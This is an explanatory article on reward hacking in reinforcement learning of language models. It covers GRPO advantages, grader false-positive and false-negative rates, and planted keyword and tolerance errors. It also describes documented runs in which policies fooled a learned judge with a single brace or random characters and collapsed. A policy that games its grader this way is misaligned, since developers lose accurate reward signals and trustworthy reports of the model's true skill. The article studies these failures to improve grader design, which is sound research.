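# Reward hacking and grader design: what learned judges and soft scores hide in training, and what strict programmatic graders reveal

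## What a grader does in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader gives each one a numerical score, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The procedure has access only to the scores, not to the task itself, so if the grader gives high scores to bad answers, the model drifts toward bad answers, and its average score can rise as it does. Reward hacking is the usual name for a rise in score that comes from exploiting grading errors, without a matching improvement in the intended skill.

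Some graders are ten lines of code that compare a final answer with a stored one, and others are language models instructed to rate text. The arithmetic of a single training step shows why the choice matters so much.

### One training step on one problem

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 because a program can compute the right answer exactly, in this case 79.637. The sums come from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates exercises with checkable answers.

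The model being trained, called the policy, is a probability distribution over texts, so eight samples from it will usually give eight different answers. Suppose seven of them end in 79.637, 79.647, 79.6, 89.637, 2066.713 (the policy added all three numbers), −661.119 (it stopped after the subtraction) and −33.054, and the eighth reaches the length limit before giving a number. The grader is a short program that gives 1 for the exact value and 0 for anything else, so one sample scores 1 and the other seven score 0.

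Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, now compares each answer with the others in its group. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each answer $i$ with score $r_i$ it computes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The mean is 1/8, or 0.125. The correct answer is 0.875 above the mean and each of the others is 0.125 below it, so the squared distances add up to 0.875. Dividing by seven (one less than the group size, which makes this the sample standard deviation) gives 0.125, and the square root of that is about 0.354. The correct answer therefore gets an advantage of about 2.47, and each of the other seven gets about −0.35. Some writers, including Bay and Yearick (2026) in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, divide by eight instead, which changes the advantages to 2.65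 and −0.38 but makes no substantive difference.

The last step is the update. In its basic version, GRPO assigns an answer's advantage to every token in the answer, then adjusts the policy's weights so that tokens with positive advantages become more likely in that context and tokens with negative advantages become less likely. The working that led to 79.637 is adjusted in the same way whether it was sound or contained two mistakes that cancelled out. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy. Training often also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, though Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, an open-source implementation, leaves that penalty off by default, according to its documentation. The process then repeats with new problems. For its experimental reasoning model R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step and ran 10,400 steps,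 according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

Two properties of the formula matter for everything that follows.

If all eight answers get the same score, whether all right or all wrong, each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick prove that for all-or-nothing scores, with $k$ correct answers in a group of $G$, the strength of the update is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. This is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for one success in eight and zero for a unanimous group. A problem that the policy solves with probability $p$ produces a unanimous group with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight samples, that is under 1 percent for a problem the policy solves half the time, but about 66 percent for one it solves one time in twenty. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, they calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight would provide no learning signal.

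The formula also removes the scale of the scores. Suppose a language model grades eight wrong answers and gives seven of them 0.8 and the eighth 0.9 because its tone is more confident. The advantages are again 2.47 and −0.35, so GRPO reinforces the confident tone exactly as strongly as it reinforced the correct sum. Developers can turn off the division by the standard deviation, but Hugging Face warns in its documentation that the size of an update then depends on the raw scale of the rewards.

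### How a grader reaches a verdict, and how it expresses one

A developer chooses whether to grade with code or a learned model, and separately whether the grader gives an all-or-nothing verdict or a graded score. It is easy to conflate these choices by assuming that programs are strict and language models are soft.

| | All or nothing | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| **Code** | Exact match; full set of unit tests | Fraction of unit tests passed; token overlap |
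| **Learned model** | Judge with a reference answer, replying yes or no | Rubric judge; reward model |

Exact match compares the final answer with a stored one. Unit tests run submitted code on prepared inputs and check the outputs, and the score can either require every test to pass or equal the fraction that pass. Token overlap measures how many words or word sequences an answer shares with a reference text. A judge with a reference is a language model that checks whether an answer agrees with a stored one, while a rubric judge awards credit for each criterion in a list. A reward model is a network trained on human or model preferences to output a number for an answer, usually without a reference answer.

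A grader can easily move from one column to another. OpenAI's *Graders*, which documents a fine-tuning feature the company is now retiring, includes a sample judge prompt that awards 1 for an exact match with the reference, 0.5 for a similar meaning and 0 otherwise. The 0.5 option turns a judge with a reference into a graded one. Another example scores a name by approximate spelling and an email address by exact match, then averages the two, so a record with the wrong address can still earn up to half credit.

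A grader that returns only 0 or 1 can still be lenient. One of OpenAI's string checks returns 1 whenever the answer contains the reference, so it would accept "279.6371" as a correct answer to the sum above. A numerical tolerance also accepts answers that aren't exactly right. Such rules are better counted as soft scores, since they give credit for less than full success. The term "strict programmatic grader" is better kept for code that gives full credit for a fully correct answer and none for anything else.

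Soft scores are useful because a policy can learn nothing from an all-or-nothing grader until it happens to succeed. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce one fixed film quotation, with reward only for the complete string. A model that already produced it in about 3.5 percent of samples learned the task after some 40 steps without improvement. A smaller model that started at about 0.5 percent never learned it. When the reward gave credit for closeness to the target, they found that training could instil behaviour the starting model almost never showed, provided the graded reward was also correct. Soft scores cause trouble when that condition fails. OpenAI's design tips recommend a smooth score over a pass/fail grade, and the next tip is to guard against reward hacking.

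### Error rates, training reward and true reward

Suppose the grader for the same eight answers accepts anything within 1 percent of the right value instead of requiring an exact match. Then 79.647 and 79.6 pass along with 79.637. These two are false positives, wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the false positive rate in this group is two out of seven wrong answers, or 29 percent. All three accepted answers get an advantage of about 1.21, so the near misses receive the same reinforcement as the correct answer, which receives half of what it did under the exact check.

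The training reward, which drives the updates, averages 3/8 here, while the true reward, the score an error-free grader would give, is still 1/8. A developer watching the run sees the training reward, which can keep rising after the true reward has stopped.

Egashira and colleagues log both quantities, as "verifier reward" and "oracle reward", because the correct answers to their sums can be computed. Where no exact answer key is available, researchers estimate the true reward with a second grader that they have some reason to trust. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used OpenAI's model GPT-4o for this in mathematics. They compared its verdicts with human ones on 1,000 examples and found close agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). This is a pretty good estimate, but the policy's answers late in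 a training run may not resemble the examples used to check the grader.

A false negative is the opposite error, in which the grader rejects a correct answer. Strict graders do this often enough to matter. Suppose the one successful sample had written 79.6370 and the program compared it with the reference answer character by character. The whole group would then score 0, and the policy would learn nothing from having solved the problem. Huang and colleagues give the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which are equal but don't match as text.

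The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Both depend on which answers the current policy writes, so they can change during training even though the grader stays fixed. Egashira and colleagues distinguish random errors, which occur at a constant rate regardless of an answer's content, from systematic errors, which depend on the content. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors.

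### The failures at issue

Reward hacking is a rise in training reward that comes from the grader's errors, without a matching improvement on the task. The model doesn't have to plan this. A sample happens to get too high a score because of a grader error, which gives it a positive advantage. Training then makes similar answers slightly more common in the next batch, where they earn positive advantages again.

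Sometimes the exploited pattern interferes with solving the problem, and the true reward falls as training continues. Egashira and colleagues call this collapse, and reserve "complete collapse" for runs that end near the level of random guessing. In saturation, nearly every answer gets the same score, so the advantages vanish and learning stops. A successful run ideally ends this way, with the policy solving every problem, but a grader that accepts every answer produces the same flat reward curve.

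A policy can also stop following the required format. Programs that grade mathematics generally need the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and if it isn't there they have nothing to compare. DeepSeek rewarded format separately in R1-Zero, with the same weight as accuracy. Once every answer in a group is properly formatted, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out of the advantage, so it affects training only while some answers are still misformatted.

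Finally, training may damage skills the model had before it began. In an extreme case, Clay and colleagues replaced the grader with random numbers. On a broad mix of prompts, this made the model's outputs more scattered and degraded its capabilities. But on a narrow set of mathematics prompts, random rewards can strengthen answers that were already probable, which may look like progress if those answers were mostly right.

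### From reward models to code, and back to judges

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO with a learned grader. A reward model scored 64 answers to each mathematics question, although its own training labels came from a rule that checked whether answers were correct. Graded scores were attractive because they let GRPO reinforce answers by different amounts. But the paper also noted that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy, so the reward model was continually retrained on the policy's new answers, mixed with 10 percent older data.

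DeepSeek dropped this arrangement for reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1*, first posted in January 2025. In mathematics, the grader used rules to compare the boxed answer with the known one, and in competition programming it ran the submitted code on test cases. The company said it made the change because it had observed that neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes substantial computing power and complicates the pipeline. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Many later projects copied the method.

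DeepSeek still used reward models for R1, the model it built after R1-Zero, because R1 also had to be helpful and safe in ordinary conversation, and no program can check that. It trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers and a safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. The final stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it found that more steps with them might lead to reward hacking. In the journal version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) name writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to construct, and describe scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open problem.

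Developers use language models as judges anyway, because much of what people want from a language model looks more like writing than like arithmetic. Rubric judges now supply rewards for open-ended answers, and OpenAI's documentation advises using a language model as the judge where code isn't sufficient. Developers have also brought judges back into mathematics to recheck answers that a rule has rejected. Huang and colleagues built a grader in which a small language model reads only the answers that the program has marked wrong, so an answer such as "180 minutes" can still be accepted.

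## How the reward can rise while accuracy falls

When a grader gives only 1 or 0, its average score over a batch of answers depends on three numbers: the policy's true accuracy $a$, the grader's false negative rate (FNR) and its false positive rate (FPR). A share $a$ of the answers is correct, and the grader accepts all of those except the fraction FNR. The other $1-a$ are wrong, and the grader accepts the fraction FPR of them. The average training reward is the sum of the two:

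$$R = a(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}$$

Collecting the terms in $a$ gives a more useful form:

$$R = \text{FPR} + J\,a, \qquad J = 1-\text{FNR}-\text{FPR}$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index, or Youden's J. It equals the share of correct answers that the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A perfect grader has a $J$ of 1, a grader that ignores correctness has a $J$ of 0, and a negative $J$ means that wrong answers pass more often than right ones. (Graded scores need separate treatment, since a score of 0.5 is neither an acceptance nor a rejection.)

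If the two error rates stay fixed, the judge's average reward is a linear function of accuracy with slope $J$. When accuracy falls from 0.50 to 0.20, the average reward from a judge with an FPR of 0.05 and an FNR of 0.02 falls from about 0.52 to 0.24, which is an obvious drop. With a much worse grader, with an FPR of 0.40 and an FNR of 0.30, the average still falls, but only from 0.55 to 0.46. As long as $J$ is positive, constant error rates can shrink the decline but can't reverse it. For the reward to rise while accuracy falls, at least one error rate has to change during training.

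A grader's error rate can stay constant during training even when the grader repeats the same errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied unit tests that accept the same wrong programs every time those programs appear. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, the leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems moved by only 0.20. The false positives did not grow over 800 steps, so the reward curve was too high by a roughly constant amount.

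### A judge and a strict grader on the same run

In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the judge's false positive rate rises as the policy changes. A strict program grades the same answers, but its grades don't affect training.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Judge's FNR | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Judge's $J$ | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| **Judge's average score** | **0.52** | **0.84** |
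| Strict grader's FPR | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Strict grader's FNR | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Strict grader's $J$ | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| **Strict grader's average score** | **0.44** | **0.18** |

The directions of the errors are realistic. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes language-model judges as crediting incorrect solutions and rule-based checkers as rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite average false negative rates of 7 to 14 percent for rule-based checkers in mathematics.

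At the start, wrong answers that the judge accepts make up 2.5 percent of all answers and about 5 percent of accepted ones. By the end, those shares are 64 percent and 77 percent. Even if the FPR rose only to 0.40 instead of 0.80, the judge's average reward would stay at 0.52 while the policy lost more than half its accuracy.

False negatives can also make the strict curve misleading. If accuracy stays at 0.50 but the policy drifts toward a notation that the program can't parse, and the program's FNR rises from 0.14 to 0.40, the strict average falls from 0.44 to about 0.31. If the policy then returns to the old notation, the average climbs back, and a developer may mistake this for progress in mathematics. A falling FNR can even mask a modest loss of accuracy. If the FNR falls from 0.40 to 0.05 while accuracy falls from 0.50 to 0.40, the strict average rises from 0.31 to 0.39.

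But a strict grader can't overstate accuracy by much. The difference between its average and true accuracy is $(1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR}$, which never exceeds the FPR. If the FPR stays at 0.01, a reading of 0.18 means that true accuracy is at least 0.17. Because the judge's FNR is low, its reading of 0.84 means that accuracy is at most about 0.85. At the start of the run, these limits put accuracy between 0.43 and 0.53. By the end, the range is 0.17 to about 0.85, and the gap between the two curves has grown from 0.08 to 0.66.

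Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out exactly when reward and correctness part ways. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from automated checks.) They assume a fixed grader with no false negatives. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the grader accepts and $q$ the share of those that are wrong, so that the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. With a dot for the rate of change, correctness falls whenever

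$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

The left side is the correctness lost because the accepted answers get worse, and the right side is the correctness gained because the grader accepts more answers. Under idealized training $p$ never decreases, so whenever the left side is larger, the reward rises as the policy gets worse.

In Moya and colleagues' analysis, two mechanisms can make $q$ grow. The first is hack bias, where accepted wrong answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so their influence increases as they become more common. The second is leakage, where the same change in the weights that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more. Suppose confident, tidy layouts are more common among correct answers than among rejected ones, and most common among accepted errors. Learning to write tidily would then make all accepted answers more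 likely, but the errors most of all. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it counteracts hack bias and may stop it, so growth in $q$ at one point in a run doesn't guarantee growth later.

They also prove that the training record (every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient from a run) can't reveal the problem if the grader's verdicts are the only information about correctness. The record then has the same statistical distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, so a monitor that uses only this record will raise an alarm equally often in both cases. The theorem doesn't apply to someone who can tell a right answer from a wrong one, because they bring new information.

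### The case that imperfect graders are good enough

Several studies have found that training still works with a surprising amount of grading error. These studies mostly add the errors at random, at rates the policy can't influence.

The most developed theory comes from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, who ask whether grading errors only slow learning (its rate) or can change the outcome (its fate). Correct answers score $1-\text{FNR}$ on average and wrong ones score FPR, so the average gap between them is $J$. In GRPO the average gap in advantage is then $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the group's scores. In their simplified model, with only "good" and "bad" answers to a problem and a learning rate $\eta$, accuracy changes at the rate

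$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,a^2(1-a)^2$$

Everything on the right-hand side is positive except possibly $J$. If $J$ is positive, accuracy rises toward 1 however noisy the grader is. If $J$ is zero, accuracy drifts, and if $J$ is negative, accuracy falls toward 0. A grader with a $J$ of 0.5 should need roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one to reach the same accuracy.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran unit tests on each program and then flipped the verdicts at chosen rates, with five runs per setting. The untrained model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems on its first attempt. After 1,410 steps with correct verdicts it solved 20.8 percent, and with a $J$ of 0.7 it solved 18.6 percent. At a $J$ of zero it barely improved, to 13.4 percent, and at −0.1 it fell to 0.16 percent. The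 sign of $J$ predicted the direction of change each time. The claim about where training ends up is less secure, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped and the paper leaves open where they would have ended.

Rad and colleagues also compared the two kinds of random error at the same $J$ of 0.3. A grader that rejected 70 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones produced a model that solved 16.0 percent of the problems. A grader that accepted 70 percent of wrong answers and rejected no correct ones produced one that solved 14.6 percent, so false positives did more damage. They connect this to their predictions for the last stage of learning, but those predictions imply that the second grader should have won. The spread $\sigma$ explains the result better. On a problem that the policy solves 13 percent of the time, the first grader gives nearly every answer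 a 0, so the spread is small (about 0.19) and the occasional success gets a large advantage. The second grader gives a mixture of ones and zeros with a spread of about 0.44, which makes learning less than half as fast. By the same formula, the order reverses above 50 percent accuracy. It is therefore fair to say that random false positives do more damage than random false negatives on hard problems, but this probably doesn't hold in general.

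Training can still produce most of its usual gain when the rewards are extremely noisy. Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on a random 40 percent of questions, which corresponds to a $J$ of 0.2. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82 to 72.02 percent on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.85 percent after training without noise. When half the rewards were flipped, which makes $J$ zero, the model failed to learn.

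Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and scored each program by the fraction of tests it passed. With a fixed probability, they inverted every test result for a whole group of answers. Late in training, the average score on validation problems was 0.890 without noise. The score stayed within one percentage point of this at every tested inversion rate up to 20 percent, was 2.0 points lower at 30 percent, and fell substantially at 40 percent. The differences up to 30 percent are small and were measured on only 90 validation problems. At the 20 percent rate, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The paper does not give a safe error rate.

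Inverting a whole group is also an unusually mild error. It changes the sign of every advantage, which reverses the ranking of the answers. If this happens to a fraction $p$ of groups, the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the correct one, so it keeps the correct sign for any $p$ below one half. Inverting the results of individual answers scrambles the ranking within a group, and this did more harm. At a rate of 10 percent, Plesner and colleagues found that the best validation score averaged 0.864 when they inverted individual answers and 0.891 when they inverted groups, though the first figure comes from only two runs.

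El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), by contrast, describe this sort of training as "highly sensitive to noise" in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. In their experiments, as Gupta and Joshi summarize them, independent random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of the loss may come from the set-up, since restoring GRPO's usual clipping rule recovered about 6 points in a short test. Their runs also penalized drift from the starting model. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, such a penalty makes the policy settle short of full accuracy, and further short when $J$ is lower. With this penalty, then, noise lowers the accuracy at which the policy settles, and longer training may not help.

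The choice of policy also matters. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were flipped, even though $J$ was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slow learning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes differences like this to how well a model already fits the task. Its Qwen model could improve at mathematics with poor reward signals, but neither that model nor its Llama model gained meaningfully from spurious rewards on hard logic puzzles. A noise tolerance measured on Qwen models and mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to other combinations of model and task.

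The random-noise results are harder to apply when a grader repeats its mistakes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) sampled 96 model answers to each selected question and made the most common wrong answer the new answer key. The grader then rewarded the model's most likely mistake every time it appeared. Qwen models still generalized when almost all the keys were wrong, but Llama models tended to reach high training rewards and do worse on new questions.

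Plesner and colleagues also ran a version in which they didn't control the errors. Instead of executing the tests, they had a language model read each program and predict whether it would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the policy finished at 0.869 on the real tests. With a judge of 4 billion, it peaked at 0.704 by step 39 and finished at 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. Each judge accepted more than 90 percent of the correct results, so false negatives probably didn't cause the decline. This evidence is only suggestive, because there was one run per judge, and the judge scored training problems while the real tests scored validation problems. Still, the result closely resembles the invented run above, and developers have recorded the same pattern in larger runs with learned judges.

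### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues tested directly whether the reassuring results carry over to systematic errors. They used the decimal sums described earlier, with three to six terms each, and trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each of the 500 steps used 64 new problems with four answers per problem, and the training method was DAPO, a close relative of GRPO. They started from a perfect grader and planted one kind of error at a time:

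- random errors, which accepted 20 or 50 percent of wrong answers or rejected 20 or 50 percent of correct ones;
- format errors, which rejected correct answers that used (or, in another version, lacked) the LaTeX symbol that opens a displayed equation;
- language errors, which rejected correct answers written in English;
- tolerance errors, which accepted wrong answers within 10 percent, or within 100 percent, of the right value;
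- keyword errors, which accepted any answer containing a chosen word.

They sort the results into four outcomes. In an ideal run, the error rates stay near zero and the policy learns normally. In a delayed run, the true reward lags but eventually reaches a level similar to the ideal run's. In a plateau, the true reward rises and then stalls well short of the ideal run, and in a collapse it eventually falls. The accuracies below are for 500 fresh sums after training. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6 percent and OLMo 16.2 percent, sampled at the same temperature as in training.

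| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | Ideal |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers with the equation symbol | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
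| Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

With random errors, OLMo finished at 80.0 percent, 13.5 points below the clean run after the same 500 steps, so "delay" understates the effect. Otherwise the random errors did about what Rad and colleagues would predict.

Systematic false negatives also caused little lasting harm, because a policy can learn to avoid them. In the most extreme case, the language error, the grader at first rejected nearly every correct answer because nearly every answer was in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. In both cases the false negative rate dropped quickly, and training recovered after a longer delay. During this recovery, reward rises faster than accuracy because the grader is also rejecting fewer correct answers.

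With the tolerance error, the FPR rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. When the FPR is 1 and the FNR is 0, the formula for $R$ gives 1 whatever the accuracy. Training saturated long before the policy mastered the task. The policy didn't get worse, because producing nearly right answers doesn't conflict with producing right ones, but it earned little extra reward for getting the last digits correct.

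The "python" result is the strongest evidence against the theory. This grader never rejects a correct answer, so its FNR is 0 and $J$ equals $1-\text{FPR}$, which can't be negative. Under the random-noise argument, accuracy should at worst stay flat, but both models lost nearly all of their initial arithmetic ability.

The theory fails here because it assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted. With the keyword error, the grader accepts every wrong answer that contains "python" and rejects all the others. At the start of training, ordinary working earns a reward only when it is right, about a fifth of the time, while an answer containing "python" earns one every time, so training favours answers with the keyword. The policies began writing Python-like code, which they could not run, followed by made-up output, rather than just adding the word to otherwise sound working.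 In the example that Egashira and colleagues print, the code for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 is sensible enough, but the "output" is −33.054 instead of 79.637. When the keyword was "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start and then did mostly correct arithmetic, but it stopped improving because every answer now passed.

To measure this difference they define a trigger's conditional advantage. Take all the sampled answers that contain the trigger $t$, a set $S_t$, compute the advantage $A^*_i$ that each would have received from a perfect grader, and average them:

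$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

A positive conditional advantage means answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group, and a negative one means they tend to be worse. OLMo was then trained about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and frequent phrases with a positive one led to plateaus. Rare phrases with a negative value mostly died out before they could do harm. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but the first appeared in 12.8 percent of the initial answers and the second in 5.9 percent. The run with "reason step by" ended at an accuracy of 0.02, with a model that kept repeating its instructions, while the run with "let me verify" ended at 0.89.

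How dangerous a grader is therefore depends on the model being trained. When Egashira and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, it never produced the word "python", and the keyword error that had ruined the other two models had no effect. The tolerance error, which had only stalled the others, made this model collapse at every threshold they tried except the tightest, 0.01 percent. They suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding more of them taught it nothing useful.

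A low error rate at the start of training gives little protection. One experiment halved the tolerance interval, so that the grader accepted near misses only above the right value, or only below it. This grader accepts fewer wrong answers than the original, so it starts with a lower FPR and a higher $J$. It still produced worse policies, especially with OLMo, probably because accepting near misses on only one side pushes the policy toward systematic over- or underestimation, while accepting them on both sides keeps it centred on the right value. A developer who compared the two graders on a fixed sample of answers before training would have picked the one that produced worse policies.

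The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger is rewarded. When "python" earned its undeserved reward only 80 percent of the time, neither model collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy began to recover after about step 100. At 50 percent, the models stopped exploiting the word. One would expect this if training favors the style with the higher average reward, since ordinary working can reach about 90 percent accuracy and so eventually earns more than a trick that is rewarded less often than that.

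These results come from one arithmetic task with planted errors, and a real judge is likely to have many overlapping weaknesses. The pattern did hold across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a model with 32 billion parameters. The experimenters also substituted the perfect grader on some steps. Using it on every tenth step turned a plateau into something closer to a delay, but the "python" runs still collapsed, a little more slowly. Preventing the collapse took a perfect grader on every second step. In most cases the flawed grader's FPR still climbed to 1. The policy had learned to combine the trigger with correct working, so the flawed grader accepted everything and gave it no training signal. The improvement came from the steps with the perfect grader.

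## Training runs in which a learned judge was fooled

Egashira and colleagues knew what their graders would get wrong because they had planted the errors. A developer who trains against a language-model judge doesn't have a list of its weaknesses, and may discover them only after the model has learned to exploit them. Two such runs, one in mathematics and one in factual question answering, are documented well enough to follow from start to finish.

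### A brace in place of an answer

Huang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with their combined grader, in which a small language model rechecks answers that a program has rejected and can overrule the program. The training problems came from DeepScaleR, an open collection of math problems with known answers. Each batch had 1,024 problems with eight answers each, and a run took about three days on 32 Nvidia H100 processors. They used GRPO with no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

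The program was an open-source checker from Hugging Face. The first model used to recheck the answers it rejected was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model not specially trained as a judge. This worked well. With the model rechecking, the policy's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 percent to 57.3 percent at the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model being trained), compared with 55.0 percent when the program graded alone.

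Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the judge. They collected eight answers to each of 1,000 problems, had GPT-4o mark the answers against the references, and fine-tuned the judge on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. They tested the result on answers that the program had rejected. Averaged over four datasets, the judge's precision, meaning the share of its acceptances that were correct, went from 0.68 to 0.73. Its recall, the share of correct answers that it accepted, went from 0.49 to 0.62. (On DeepScaleR alone, recall rose from 0.50 to 0.58 and precision slipped from 0.70 to 0.69.)

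For about 450 iterations the run with the new judge looked normal, and then the training reward surged. At every checkpoint, Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems. The GPT-4o score did not rise with the reward, and toward the end of training it fell steeply, as did accuracy on the benchmarks. With only the training reward to go on, the surge would have looked like a breakthrough. The best checkpoint averaged only 55.6 percent, so most of the gain made with the original judge would have been lost even without the collapse.

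Most of the exploits were either a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long string of random characters. One problem asked for 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, which is 0.3, and the policy's final answer was "{". In its written reasoning, the judge treated the brace as a set containing only 0.3, called that set equivalent to the number, and gave full credit. In another case, the reference answer was 2039191 and the policy's answer was several lines of random characters, which the judge also declared equivalent. The judge had been trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, but only on answers from a competent model, and presumably very few of those answers were single braces.

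One might expect the program to block this, since no sensible rule matches a brace to 0.3. The program did reject the brace. But a rejection only passed the answer on to the judge, so the program could add acceptances and never veto one. If the judge's error rates are measured on the answers that the program rejects, the rates for the combined grader are

$$\text{FNR} = \text{FNR}_{\text{program}} \times \text{FNR}_{\text{judge}}$$

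$$\text{FPR} = \text{FPR}_{\text{program}} + (1-\text{FPR}_{\text{program}})\,\text{FPR}_{\text{judge}}$$

The first line is the reason to build such a grader. In the tests on DeepScaleR, the program rejected 6.5 percent of correct answers and the fine-tuned judge rejected 42 percent of those, so together they should reject 2.7 percent, which is what Huang and colleagues measured. The second line is the weakness. The program's false positive rate is close to zero, so the combined rate is almost equal to the judge's, and for gibberish it is exactly equal. If a policy writes only gibberish, its accuracy is zero and its average reward is the rate at which the judge accepts gibberish.

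This weakness was hard to see in the tests before training. On DeepScaleR, the combined grader's precision was 98.3 percent with the fine-tuned judge and 98.6 percent with the original one, because the program accounted for most of the acceptances in both cases. Training then collapsed with the fine-tuned judge but stayed healthy with the original.

The exploit probably got started on hard problems. If a policy fails a problem in all eight attempts but the judge accepts one of them, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as the only correct answer in a group would get. Ordinary working gets no reward on such problems, so this matters even if the judge accepts braces only occasionally.

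The same problem appeared on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, another mathematics collection, the reward diverged from the GPT-4o score at about step 400, and the best checkpoint reached 55.5 percent, compared with 58.7 percent with the program alone. On WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance, the gap opened after about 200 steps and grew to roughly 0.2. The resulting policy scored 35.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, down from 36.4 percent before training.

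Huang and colleagues may be right to conclude that fine-tuning tends to make judges easier to exploit, but their comparison also changed the prompt. Their printed prompt for judges without fine-tuning includes an instruction to give 0 to nonsensical answers, such as a random string. The prompt for the fine-tuned judge omits that instruction and adds the original question. If they used the same prompts during training, as the printed examples from the hacked run suggest, the missing instruction could explain part of the difference. Fine-tuning also can't be enough on its own to cause the hacking, because on Skywork-OR1 a different fine-tuned judge of the same size, general-verifier, raised accuracy to 60.6 percent.

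In separate probes, Huang and colleagues fooled the original judge fairly often with trivial strings, so the healthy run doesn't show that the judge was safe. They suspect that their policy just wasn't strong enough to exploit this weakness.

They had more lasting success with xVerify-3B-Ia, a discriminative judge that outputs its verdict without writing out reasoning first. Over 550 steps, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the GPT-4o score at the checkpoints they list. Both fell between steps 400 and 450, the reward from 0.555 to 0.524 and the GPT-4o score from 0.552 to 0.523. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 6.9 percent at step 50 to 21.7 percent at the end, compared with 17.8 percent at the best checkpoint of the hacked run.

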